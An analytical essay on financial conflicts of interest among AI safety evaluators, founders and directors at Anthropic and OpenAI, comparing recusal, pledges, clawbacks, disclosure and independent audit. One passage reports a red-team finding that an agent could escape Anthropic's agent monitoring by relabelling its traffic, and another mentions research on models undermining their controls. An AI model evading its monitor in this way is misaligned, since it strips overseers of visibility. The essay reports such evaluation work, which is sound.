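The founders could sell most of their shares without losing control of the company. Each can sell or give away 98% of the shares owned at the listing before losing a vote over the founders' special share, according to Mint. Kaplan's remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million, and a 5% fall in the share price would cost him $20 million, compared with nearly $1 billion now. That $20 million is still much more than most evaluators could lose.

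A diversified fund might still leave someone as rich as Kaplan with a conflict of interest. Federal rules treat such funds as harmless because any one company is a small part of them. But if Kaplan put the $15 billion left after federal tax into an index fund, and Anthropic made up 2% of the index, he would indirectly own $300 million of Anthropic shares. He would need a fund that excluded Anthropic, and ideally its suppliers and largest investors too.

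A founder who refused to sell could give up the safety post instead. A Responsible Scaling Officer could do this easily, but Dario Amodei makes the final determination because he is chief executive. He could delegate it, but the delegate would still report to him and know what he owned.

### Why a blind trust does not solve the problem

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages someone's investments without telling her what the trust holds. This works if the trustee replaces the original investments, so that the owner eventually does not know which decisions would make her richer.

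A founder who puts only Anthropic shares into such a trust knows what is in it. If the trustee keeps them, a delay that lowers the share price costs the founder as much as before. Federal ethics rules therefore treat an official's original assets as a known interest until the trustee tells the official that they have been disposed of or are nearly worthless. During a lock-up, the trustee can't sell the shares either.

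A trust could still prevent a founder from timing sales around safety news, because the trustee would choose the dates. Preset trading plans already prevent much of this timing. Removing the conflict would require instructing the trustee to sell all the shares and keeping the founder out of safety decisions until the sales were complete.

### OpenAI's voting rule of 2019

Recusal lets people keep their shares but bars them from decisions in which they have a financial interest. OpenAI adopted a form of recusal when it created its for-profit arm in March 2019. It announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could have financial stakes in the new company. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the nonprofit's mission might conflict, including payouts to investors and employees.

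The rule was strict about ownership but vague about which decisions it covered. For example, it was unclear whether it applied to Altman's dismissal in November 2023. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists the other directors as Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Brockman was absent from the meeting. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and, like other staff, presumably held equity. If replacing the chief executive counted as a decision where profit and mission might conflict, Sutskever should not have voted, leaving three of the six directors to decide. If it counted as an ordinary personnel matter, he was free to vote. OpenAI has not explained which interpretation the board used.

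The rule also did not protect directors without financial stakes from people who had them. Two of the three directors who had fired Altman resigned when he returned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts.

In later descriptions of its structure, OpenAI still promised a majority of independent directors, who would hold no equity, but left out the 2019 voting rule. Under the agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware as part of its October 2025 restructuring, the directors of OpenAI Group PBC must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. The main published terms do not include the 2019 rule.

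The 2019 rule limited who could vote, whereas the 2025 terms limit the reasons directors may act on. Outsiders can check a limit on voting against a list of shareholdings. They can hardly check a director's reasons, because a director with shares may honestly believe that a release serves the mission. The experiments on sincere bias suggest that she would often be unaware of her shares' influence.

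The newer terms are broader in one respect, because they apply to every director and every safety question, while the 2019 rule applied only if someone recognised a conflict. They would also allow a court or attorney general to act if emails showed directors discussing the share price when they should have been discussing a safeguard.

Neither approach deals with what the nonprofit owns. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company in the restructuring. At the 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a stake of that size would be worth about $220 billion, though new investment may have diluted it. Under the federal treatment of organisations, the stake would count as the interest of every Foundation director, including the members of the Safety and Security Committee. The directors could not spend the money on themselves, but a delay might leave them with less to give away.

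The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a founder who sells too much stock can lose their place in the group that controls the special share. OpenAI's old rule worked in the opposite direction, since in 2019 a director with a stake lost the vote on certain decisions. Anthropic's rule is sensible in that investors may not want someone with nothing to lose controlling the company, but it means that no founder can divest completely and keep this power.

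### When nearly every expert has shares

Recusal is easy when one director out of nine owns part of a supplier, but much harder when the conflict comes from the employer's standard pay. Suppose 40 people at a developer understand its biological tests well enough to judge them, and 38 of them have equity. If all 38 recuse themselves, the other two have to make every judgement, and they may be the newest or least experienced.

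The company could exclude only staff with more than, say, $1 million in vested and unvested shares from judging safety compliance. At a fast-growing company, that could exclude most of the senior staff, and more would pass the limit each quarter as the share price rose. The rule would also favour junior employees, who have less to lose on their shares but depend more on their managers.

Government agencies also sometimes need experts who have conflicts of interest, though the problem is milder there. An agency may let such an expert sit on an advisory committee if it certifies that the need for her services outweighs the possible conflict. An AI developer could likewise require a written waiver that names the evaluator's stake, explains why nobody else can do the work and goes to someone outside the chain of command. Even if every evaluator received a waiver, the board would at least learn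 how many people with conflicts it relied on.

An evaluator who holds shares could also advise on the decision without taking part in it. She would present the results and answer questions, then leave before the group discussed whether the model had crossed a threshold. This would limit her influence over the conclusion, but she would still have chosen which tests to run and which weaknesses to mention. Recusal at that stage therefore achieves little when most of the judgement goes into producing the evidence.

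Managers could also use a recusal rule to exclude a critic. Suppose a strict member of a safety committee still owns shares in a former employer that competes with the developer. She has a conflict of interest, because delaying the developer could help her old company. If the chief executive enforced the rule against her but gave waivers to colleagues who held ten times as much stock in the developer, the committee would become more lenient. Someone other than the chief executive should therefore decide who steps aside and record the reason.

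Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. Such a committee could take over a judgement when officers recuse themselves, but its members might have conflicts too. According to Financial Express, three Anthropic directors besides the founders had shares in their own names before the listing. Reed Hastings and Christopher Liddell each had stock units worth about $780,000 at the offer price, and Vas Narasimhan had about $14.6 million in shares and units.

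### Charitable pledges

All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give 80% of their personal holdings to charity. The pledges are not legally binding, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*. If Kaplan honored his pledge, he would still have about $4 billion, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost him roughly $200 million.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation matching programme, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company adds three shares for each share given by an early employee, and one for each share given by an employee whose offer letter came on or after 17 May 2024. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees may have pledged about $23 billion, with about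 $53 billion to come from the company.

Some of these donations are complete, which makes them firmer than the founders' promises. Employees donated shares in August 2026, and Anthropic made its matching contribution in October with about 28 million non-voting shares, which its board valued at about $2 billion. Given the matching ratios, the employees must have donated between about 9 million and 28 million shares. By comparison, the company has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September. UA.News reports that the final amount depends on whether employees keep their commitments.

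Donors may still want a high share price because it gives their chosen charities more money. How much this matters depends on how they value a dollar for charity compared with a dollar for themselves. Let *H* be the value of an employee's shares, *g* the fraction she has pledged, *m* the number of shares the company adds for each one she gives, and *w* the value she puts on a charitable dollar. Her effective stake in the share price is

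*H* × [(1 − *g*) + *w* × *g* × (1 + *m*)]

The table gives this stake as a percentage of *H*, assuming that founders receive no match and that employees pledge half their shares.

| Value of a charitable dollar (*w*) | Founder, 80% pledged | Employee, half pledged, 1:1 match | Employee, half pledged, 3:1 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 25 cents | 40% | 75% | 100% |
| 50 cents | 60% | 100% | 150% |
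| One dollar | 100% | 150% | 250% |

A founder who values charitable giving as much as personal spending has the same interest in the share price after pledging shares to charity as before. Matching increases that interest. If an early employee values both equally and pledges half her shares with a three-to-one match, her stake is two and a half times what it would be without the pledge. The pledge reduces her conflict only if she values a charitable dollar at less than 25 cents of her own money, and people who value charity that little seldom give away half their wealth.

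The causes donors support may make leniency easier to justify. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. An evaluator could tell herself that the safety research funded by a higher share price would do more good than a short delay to a model's release. She might be right, but she would be basing her decision on a judgement about philanthropy rather than on the model she was supposed to evaluate.

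A completed donation removes the conflict if the charity sells the shares promptly. Many donors instead use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they recommend grants. If the fund keeps the shares, the donor still has a reason to want the share price to rise. Dario Amodei can also vote 4,621,120 shares that such funds own, worth about $384 million at the offer price.

Pledging shares to charity can also give employees some voting power. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, employees receive Class E shares, which pay nothing but carry votes on limited matters. thezvi reads the prospectus as allotting these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged.

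Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund could give even an evaluator who owns no shares an interest in the share price. The fund started with nearly 850 million shares, or 5% of the company. The board may add up to another 2% each time the share price rises by half. The next threshold is $124.50, at which an extra 2% would be worth more than $40 billion. The shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November and would have to rise another 17% to reach it. An evaluator who believed strongly in the fund's work might hesitate to report something that would prevent that rise.

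### Bonuses for meeting safety targets

A developer could let staff keep their shares and pay them more for good safety results. Microsoft has tied part of its senior leaders' bonuses to cybersecurity since 2024. The difficulty is finding a measure of safety that staff can't improve by reporting fewer problems.

The drilling company Transocean awarded its executives part of their safety bonus for 2010, although its Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded that April and killed 11 people. In its 2011 proxy statement, the company called 2010 its best year for safety. The bonus formula used the rate and potential severity of incidents across the company, and Transocean had done well by those measures. After public criticism, the executives gave the safety money to the victims' families.

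At an AI developer, the incentive to stay quiet could be even stronger because insiders find many of the problems. Suppose each evaluator gets a $100,000 bonus for a year with no recorded breach of the safety framework, and one of them finds a breach that outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering. She loses $100,000 if she reports it, but only $20,000 on average if she stays quiet. To make reporting the better financial choice, the company would have to add a penalty of more than $400,000 for concealment that is later discovered.

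Paying for each problem found would encourage evaluators to report trivial ones. A participant in the 2024 discussion of cash pay suggested paying evaluators nothing until someone could prove them right, then awarding a huge prize. Another replied that this would exclude competent people without other income and make them vulnerable to pressure. A correct warning may also be impossible to prove, because if the company withholds a model after an evaluator warns of a disaster, the disaster does not happen.

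The company could pay for accuracy on smaller questions that have clear answers. For example, an evaluator might estimate the chance *x* that outside testers will bypass a safeguard within 30 days. She would receive

$10,000 × [1 − (*x* − *y*)²]

where *y* is 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail. If she really thinks the chance is 30%, she expects $7,900 by reporting 30% and $7,500 by reporting 10%. She does best on average by stating what she believes.

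This avoids rewarding leniency, but the incentive in the example is weak. Understating the risk costs her only $400, whereas in the earlier example a strict finding cost the evaluator with $2 million in shares an expected $5,000. Larger payments would help. But the method can't distinguish a 1% chance that a model causes a catastrophe from a 0.1% chance, because nobody can observe enough releases.

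### Deferred pay and clawbacks

Deferred pay stays at risk until more is known about a decision. The Financial Stability Board's standards for large banks, for example, call for deferring much of senior executives' variable pay for at least three years. If an AI developer deferred an evaluator's bonus in the same way, she could still lose money over a model that failed a year after release.

A clawback would have to put a very large sum at risk to deter someone from accepting a small chance of catastrophe. In the earlier example, an officer with $2 million in shares expected to be $80,000 better off by releasing a model that had a 1% chance of destroying the company. A clawback would outweigh that gain only if it covered more than $8 million of her other pay. If the chance of disaster were 0.1%, it would have to cover about $98 million.

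The form of the deferred pay also matters. If it consists of shares, she still gains when the price rises, which may add to the pressure for release. A fixed sum, paid in ten years if the company has not collapsed, would not grow after a successful launch. It would give her a reason to avoid the company's collapse, but no particular reason to avoid an accident that killed many people and left the company solvent.

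Listed companies in the United States must already have a policy for recovering executives' bonuses when the company corrects its accounts. Anthropic has to follow this rule, but it does not cover safety. If an unsafe model caused terrible harm but the accounts were correct, executives could keep their full bonuses under the rule.

Before a lab could claw back pay over a safety failure, someone would have to decide that a failure had occurred and who was responsible. In 2017, the directors of Wells Fargo took back about $75 million from two former executives over accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission. They acted after regulators had fined the bank and the scandal had become public. Directors would face less pressure to act on an AI failure that only insiders knew about, and they might have approved the model's release themselves.

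Clawbacks can also discourage people from reopening old decisions. Suppose a new evaluator discovers that a model released two years ago should have failed its tests. If reporting this would cost 20 of her colleagues $500,000 each, she has a reason to stay quiet. The company could make reporting easier by exempting anyone who promptly reported their own mistake and reserving the penalty for concealment or recklessness. This would better protect honest evaluators, but investigators would have to prove what people knew.

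Staff also have reason to distrust any new power over earned pay, given OpenAI's 2024 threats against vested equity. A vague clause on "conduct harmful to safety" could let a company punish a former employee who told the press about a danger. A clawback would be safer if it listed its triggers, excluded criticism of the company and left the decision to an outside arbitrator.

### Windfall equity

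Another participant in the 2024 discussion suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that safely and massively improved people's lives. An evaluator who held it would gain nothing from a product that raised the share price for a year and then caused a disaster.

Whether an evaluator's payment depends on the company's success or the world's can reverse her incentives. Suppose releasing a powerful model now has a 70% chance of a wonderful outcome and a 30% chance of a catastrophe. If the company waits five years, the chance of a wonderful outcome for the world rises to 90%, but there is only a 20% chance that this company will produce it. The evaluator does better from an immediate release if her equity pays out based on the company's success, but better from waiting if the payout depends on how the world fares.

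Even under the second version, the equity pays nothing after either a catastrophe or a permanent halt to AI development. If the only choices were to stop for good or to accept a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of disaster, the holder would have a financial incentive to gamble. She would presumably care about surviving, but the equity would give her no further reason to stop.

Someone would also have to decide whether AI had turned out well. If the company's board made that decision while its members held windfall equity, they could make themselves rich by deciding that it had. A fixed measure such as life expectancy would be harder to manipulate, but it could rise for reasons unrelated to AI and be weak evidence of whether the systems were safe. An independent panel might judge more sensibly, perhaps 20 years later, but few evaluators would accept an uncertain payment that far away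 instead of shares they could sell next year.

### What disclosure can and cannot do

Disclosure lets a person keep their shares and still make the decision, and relies on someone else to allow for the conflict. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses it for medical research. Under 21 CFR Part 54, a company seeking approval for a drug or device must report certain financial interests of the doctors who tested it. These include any payment that depends on the study's result, more than $50,000 of equity in a listed sponsor, and shares in a private sponsor whose value is hard to establish.

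If a doctor's financial interest raises serious doubts, the FDA can audit the doctor's data, ask for new analyses or another study, or refuse to rely on the results. It also considers whether the study's design limited the effect of bias, for instance by having many doctors collect data or by measuring something objective.

The FDA's financial disclosure rule would reveal little about AI evaluators if regulators copied it word for word. It requires a drug company to identify researchers who are its own employees, but not to report their individual financial stakes. The FDA already knows that employees have an interest in the outcome, and companies usually rely on outside doctors for the main trials. At AI developers, employees do most of the required testing, so an equivalent rule would have to cover their stakes.

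Disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students examined the jar more closely and advised them. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20, or about $24 when the estimators also learned of this incentive.

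The estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not enough. Their estimates averaged about $14 when advisers had no conflict, $17 when the conflict was secret and $18 when it was disclosed. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the expected discount, and may also have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

An evaluator who declares her shares at the top of a report could similarly feel that she has done her duty, and take less care over her conclusion. The officer who reads it won't know how much to allow for her bias, and may have far more shares than she does. But the experiment gave advisers no way to avoid their conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict often avoided one if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore work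 better if evaluators can swap their shares for cash before having to declare them.

### What Anthropic's listing reveals

Anthropic's investors can now see what its founders, directors and most senior executives own. They can also see that Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in shares and options, and that Daniela Amodei received $16.4 million. Directors and executive officers generally have to report their trades within two business days. Kaplan's holding appears in the prospectus, but he will have to report later trades only if he joins the board or Anthropic classes him as an executive officer.

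The ownership table can understate a director's interests. It lists no shares for Yasmin Razavi, but she is a general partner at Spark Capital, whose funds own Anthropic stock. According to a note, she disclaims ownership of the funds' shares. Reed Hastings' total leaves out a donor-advised fund he established, which expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. He could not keep any profit, but he might care how much the fund could give away.

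The published figures can also change. In October, Free Press Journal reported that Sam McCandlish, the former Responsible Scaling Officer, had about 231.8 million shares, but the later table lists 243.4 million. The difference is worth about $960 million at the offer price.

Anthropic's filings don't show what its evaluators and their managers own, which employees own shares in suppliers or competitors, how much each has pledged to charity, or who has stepped aside from a safety decision. The company could add some of this to its Risk Reports without naming junior staff. For each report, it could state how many contributors had less than $100,000 in shares, how many had more than $10 million, and whether any planned to sell within three months. An outside reviewer could receive the names and exact amounts in confidence and ask for more tests wherever the result depended on the judgement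 of someone with a large stake.

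## Giving the judgement to people who hold no shares

An AI developer could also let its staff keep their shares and have other people judge whether it met its safety commitments. The table lists the candidates by their distance from the company. Those furthest away depend least on its share price but usually know least about its models.

| Who judges | Who pays them | Who appoints and dismisses them | What they can see | Does their finding bind the company? |
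|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors or trustees without equity | The company or its nonprofit parent | Shareholders, other directors or other trustees | Mostly reports from management | Yes, where the board can overrule officers |
| Internal audit team | The company | The board, if the team is to be independent | Potentially any document, meeting or employee | No, but it goes straight to the board |
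| Embedded evaluators | Usually donors or the developer | Their own organisation, which the developer selects | Whatever systems, staff and records the contract covers | No |
| Independent auditors | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Only if a law or the safety framework attaches a consequence |

### Directors and trustees

OpenAI promised that a majority of its directors would hold no equity. Anthropic similarly described the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as "financially disinterested" when it announced the trust in 2023. Under the original terms, trustees serve for one year and elect their successors, so the chief executive can't dismiss them, although a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement.

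However, the directors the trust chooses may own shares. The trust appointed Reed Hastings in 2025. A 5% fall in the share price would cost him about $39,000 on his stock units, a trivial sum for the co-founder of Netflix. The same fall would cost Vas Narasimhan, who has a larger holding, about $730,000. Listed companies commonly pay directors in shares so that they care about the share price. Anthropic could instead pay the directors who review safety decisions a fixed sum, at very little expense.

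Directors without shares still need accurate information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that outside directors work part-time and rely on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. If officers with large holdings write the summary that reaches the board, directors with no conflicts of their own can still approve a biased conclusion.

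### An internal audit team

Schuett's remedy is a team of employees who report to the board instead of to management. Many banks and other listed companies already have one. The business teams manage their own risks, a separate risk department monitors and challenges how they do it, and internal audit checks both. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit advises the board on how reliable that estimate is.

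An internal audit team at an AI developer could sit in on discussions of test results, interview staff and read the underlying records to see whether the company was following its framework. Schuett thinks such a team is needed because a pause would be extremely expensive, which gives the people involved a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. They might also comply only superficially. In his view, developers did not appear to have an internal audit team.

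Internal auditors have practical advantages over outsiders. They can see sensitive code and unreleased models without the company worrying that trade secrets will leak. They can also talk to the same engineers every week, and an employee with a concern may find them easier to approach than a regulator.

Internal auditors are employees, so under the usual pay arrangements they would receive equity too. An internal auditor with $2 million in shares has the same stake as the evaluator whose work she checks. To protect her independence, the board would have to pay her in cash, set her salary itself and keep the power to dismiss her. Even then, as Schuett acknowledges, senior managers can capture an internal audit team. They might do this by understaffing it or giving its members good jobs elsewhere in the company.

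### METR at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer's offices but for another organisation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares them to the resident inspectors that American regulators station at nuclear power plants. The comparison is imperfect because a government agency employs those inspectors and the plant's owner can't choose a different agency.

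The nonprofit METR tried the arrangement first. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could escape monitoring altogether by changing one setting to relabel its traffic. METR noted that some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

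In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to host evaluators continuously, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

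METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's prior approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* also reports. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, but Anthropic apparently accepted less control in the final negotiations.

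According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators must also be independent of the developer and may not, for example, own its shares or take funding from it. If Anthropic applies this strictly, METR's team has no direct financial interest in Anthropic's share price. A complete rule would also have to cover shares held by evaluators' spouses, and shares in Amazon and Google, which have both invested heavily in Anthropic.

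METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. SecureBio could therefore gain from Anthropic's goodwill while judging Anthropic's work, even if nobody at SecureBio owns Anthropic shares.

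### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the most detail about its terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and a workspace.

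OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is a reasonable precaution, but it also lets the company keep out a particular critic. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. To limit this power, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

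OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, which is much broader than the categories Anthropic agreed with METR. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, but the public would not see those about unreleased models, even though some duties in OpenAI's framework apply before release.

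Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger pilot. Six staff from Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI, with rules on what they can see. They will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining the controls on it, and whether anyone would notice the model's reasoning about doing so. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

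Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's. Its researchers will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, and their work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, as ITPro reports. They may well discover serious problems, but a firm that helps to fix a model shouldn't also certify that the model is safe, because it would be judging its own work.

Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the four agreements and the choice of partners, but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce likewise describes the access in its own pilot as "not comparable" to an employee's. It expects a fuller assessment early in 2027, but the details are not final.

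None of these evaluators can stop a release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that that section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample. The criticism did not oblige Anthropic to change anything.

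Charnock and colleagues want developers to name a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must respond to the evaluators' findings. They recognise that this person may have reasons to play down a difficult finding, and a large shareholding would be one. They therefore recommend that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a body like the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government agency.

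A developer could go further and make certain findings binding. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company might delay particular actions until a reviewer finds that it complies with its framework in key areas. The officers would then lose the discretion that their shares might influence. But there would be much more reason to pressure the reviewer, so the rules on her independence would matter more.

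### The ban on auditors' shareholdings

Accountants who audit listed American companies must follow SEC Rule 2-01 on independence. An accounting firm is not independent if the firm itself, anyone on the audit team, anyone who supervises that team, or the spouse or dependant of any of these people owns even one share of the client. Unlike the rule for federal officials, Rule 2-01 has no exemption for small holdings. It also forbids fees that depend on the result and many kinds of consulting for the client, and it requires lead partners to rotate off a client after five years.

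Proposals for AI are looser. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a long-term plan for auditing the leading developers, and Charnock and colleagues discuss embedded evaluators.

| | SEC Rule 2-01 | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the client | None for the audit team, its superiors and their close family | Mandatory disclosure of financial relationships | Disclose and manage financial conflicts |
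| Fees | Must not depend on the result | Look urgently for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the client | Must not depend on the result |
| Other paid work | Many services forbidden | Covered by the same disclosure | No significant commercial ties |
| Moving to the client | One-year wait for audit staff who would oversee its financial reporting | Cooling-off periods in both directions | Cooling-off period before joining the developer or a competitor |

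Homewood and colleagues advise developers to choose a reviewer that does not also sell them consulting or model evaluations. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so this advice would matter if a developer it assessed also bought Watcher.

Charnock and colleagues reject a blanket ban on people with past connections to a developer because so few people have the necessary expertise. This is a good argument for letting former employees serve as evaluators, but a weaker one for letting them keep their shares. A strict ban on holding shares would exclude some former OpenAI employees who cannot sell until the company goes public or holds another tender offer. Until then, they could serve if they disclosed their shares and stayed out of assessments of OpenAI.

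The new laws and promises on AI define independence in less detail than Rule 2-01 does. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit" of their compliance with its safety requirements, as Charnock and colleagues describe. This is the strongest duty of its kind because a developer can't skip a year when it expects bad news. But the developer hires the auditor, and the requirement that the audit be "independent" doesn't explicitly ban owning shares. Whoever enforces the law could interpret "independent" by analogy with financial audits.

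The 2025 version of California's bill AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take reports of misconduct. A public register could expose an auditor that repeatedly cleared models that later failed. It would be more useful if each entry also listed the auditor's holdings and the share of its income that came from each client.

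In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it cited its commitment to "independent assessments of our safety controls", which suggests that it counts unpaid pilots of a few weeks or months towards that commitment. A financial auditor who had seen only the records the client chose to release could not normally sign off the accounts.

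Banning share ownership leaves a large conflict in place if the judges are paid by the company they judge. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services. Andersen could not own Enron's shares, yet it approved the company's accounts, and Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud the following year.

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $5 million a year from an AI developer and expects to keep the work for six more years. A harsh report that raised the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points would cost the firm $6 million on average. A global accounting firm could easily absorb this, while a specialist with a handful of clients might have to dismiss staff. Homewood and colleagues expect smaller auditors to feel this pressure more for the same reason. They also note that companies look for auditors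 with good reputations, so a firm that becomes known for leniency may also lose business.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where industrial plants had to commission an environmental audit every year and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system on 473 plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

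About half of the plants, chosen at random, continued under the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- A second team returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
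- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) in their chimneys, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

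Average emissions from the plants then fell by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. Much of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate figures.

Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period, and they reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the difference, since the auditors' honesty and training were the same in both cases. The result fits the experiments on sincere bias less well, because an auditor who repeatedly writes down a number just under the limit probably knows it is false.

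The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment alone might have achieved little if auditors could still have made up readings without anyone checking.

An AI version of the central pool would be fairly easy to set up. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their spending on computing, and a regulator or an independent board could pay auditors from it. Auditors would then lose no fees by criticising a developer, provided developers had no say in which auditors remained eligible. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, could run such a scheme.

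Repeat checks might work even better on software than on chimneys, since a second team can run the same test on the same version of a model. If an auditor falsifies ten of 200 test results and another team repeats 20 of the tests at random, that team has about a two in three chance of picking at least one falsified result. AI models can give different answers when a test is repeated, so the checkers would have to allow for some differences between honest results.

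Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could all measure the same pollutants. AI has only a few leading developers and perhaps a dozen organisations able to examine them, each with its own speciality. A biosecurity group drawn at random to test a model for scheming would do it badly, but an administrator could still draw lots among the two or three groups qualified for each subject.

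Paying for accuracy would also cover less of the work in judging AI safety compliance than in measuring pollution. A second engineer can check a reading of the soot leaving a chimney, but no measurement can settle whether a safeguard "sufficiently" minimises a risk. The trial therefore supports independent payment and checks for the measurable parts of a compliance judgement, such as test scores, but is less useful as a guide to interpreting the wording.

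### Hopes of a job

Evaluators at nonprofits often earn much less than the people whose work they assess, and the developers are the obvious places to find better-paid work. Suppose an evaluator would gain $1 million a year for four years by moving to a developer. If a harsh report lowered her chance of an offer by five percentage points, it would cost her $200,000 on average. In the earlier example, the insider with $2 million in shares expected to lose $5,000, so the evaluator's expected loss is 40 times as large. For a junior evaluator, an outside post could create a stronger financial conflict than equity does.

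The effect could also go the other way. Developers need people who can find flaws in a model, and an evaluator may impress them most by finding one that others missed. But she has more to fear if her report embarrasses the executives who would have to approve her appointment.

A one-year cooling-off period weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because the developer can still hire her afterwards. A longer period would put off good candidates, as Charnock and colleagues warn. They also propose rotating evaluators between developers to keep them from growing too close to the staff around them, and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

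The people who receive evaluators' complaints can also have ties to those evaluators. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, founded the research centre from which METR split off in 2023. This tie might make him take METR's concerns more seriously, but it could also make him slower to notice weaknesses in METR's work, so he might leave disputes about METR's access to another member.

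### Donors whose money comes from AI shares

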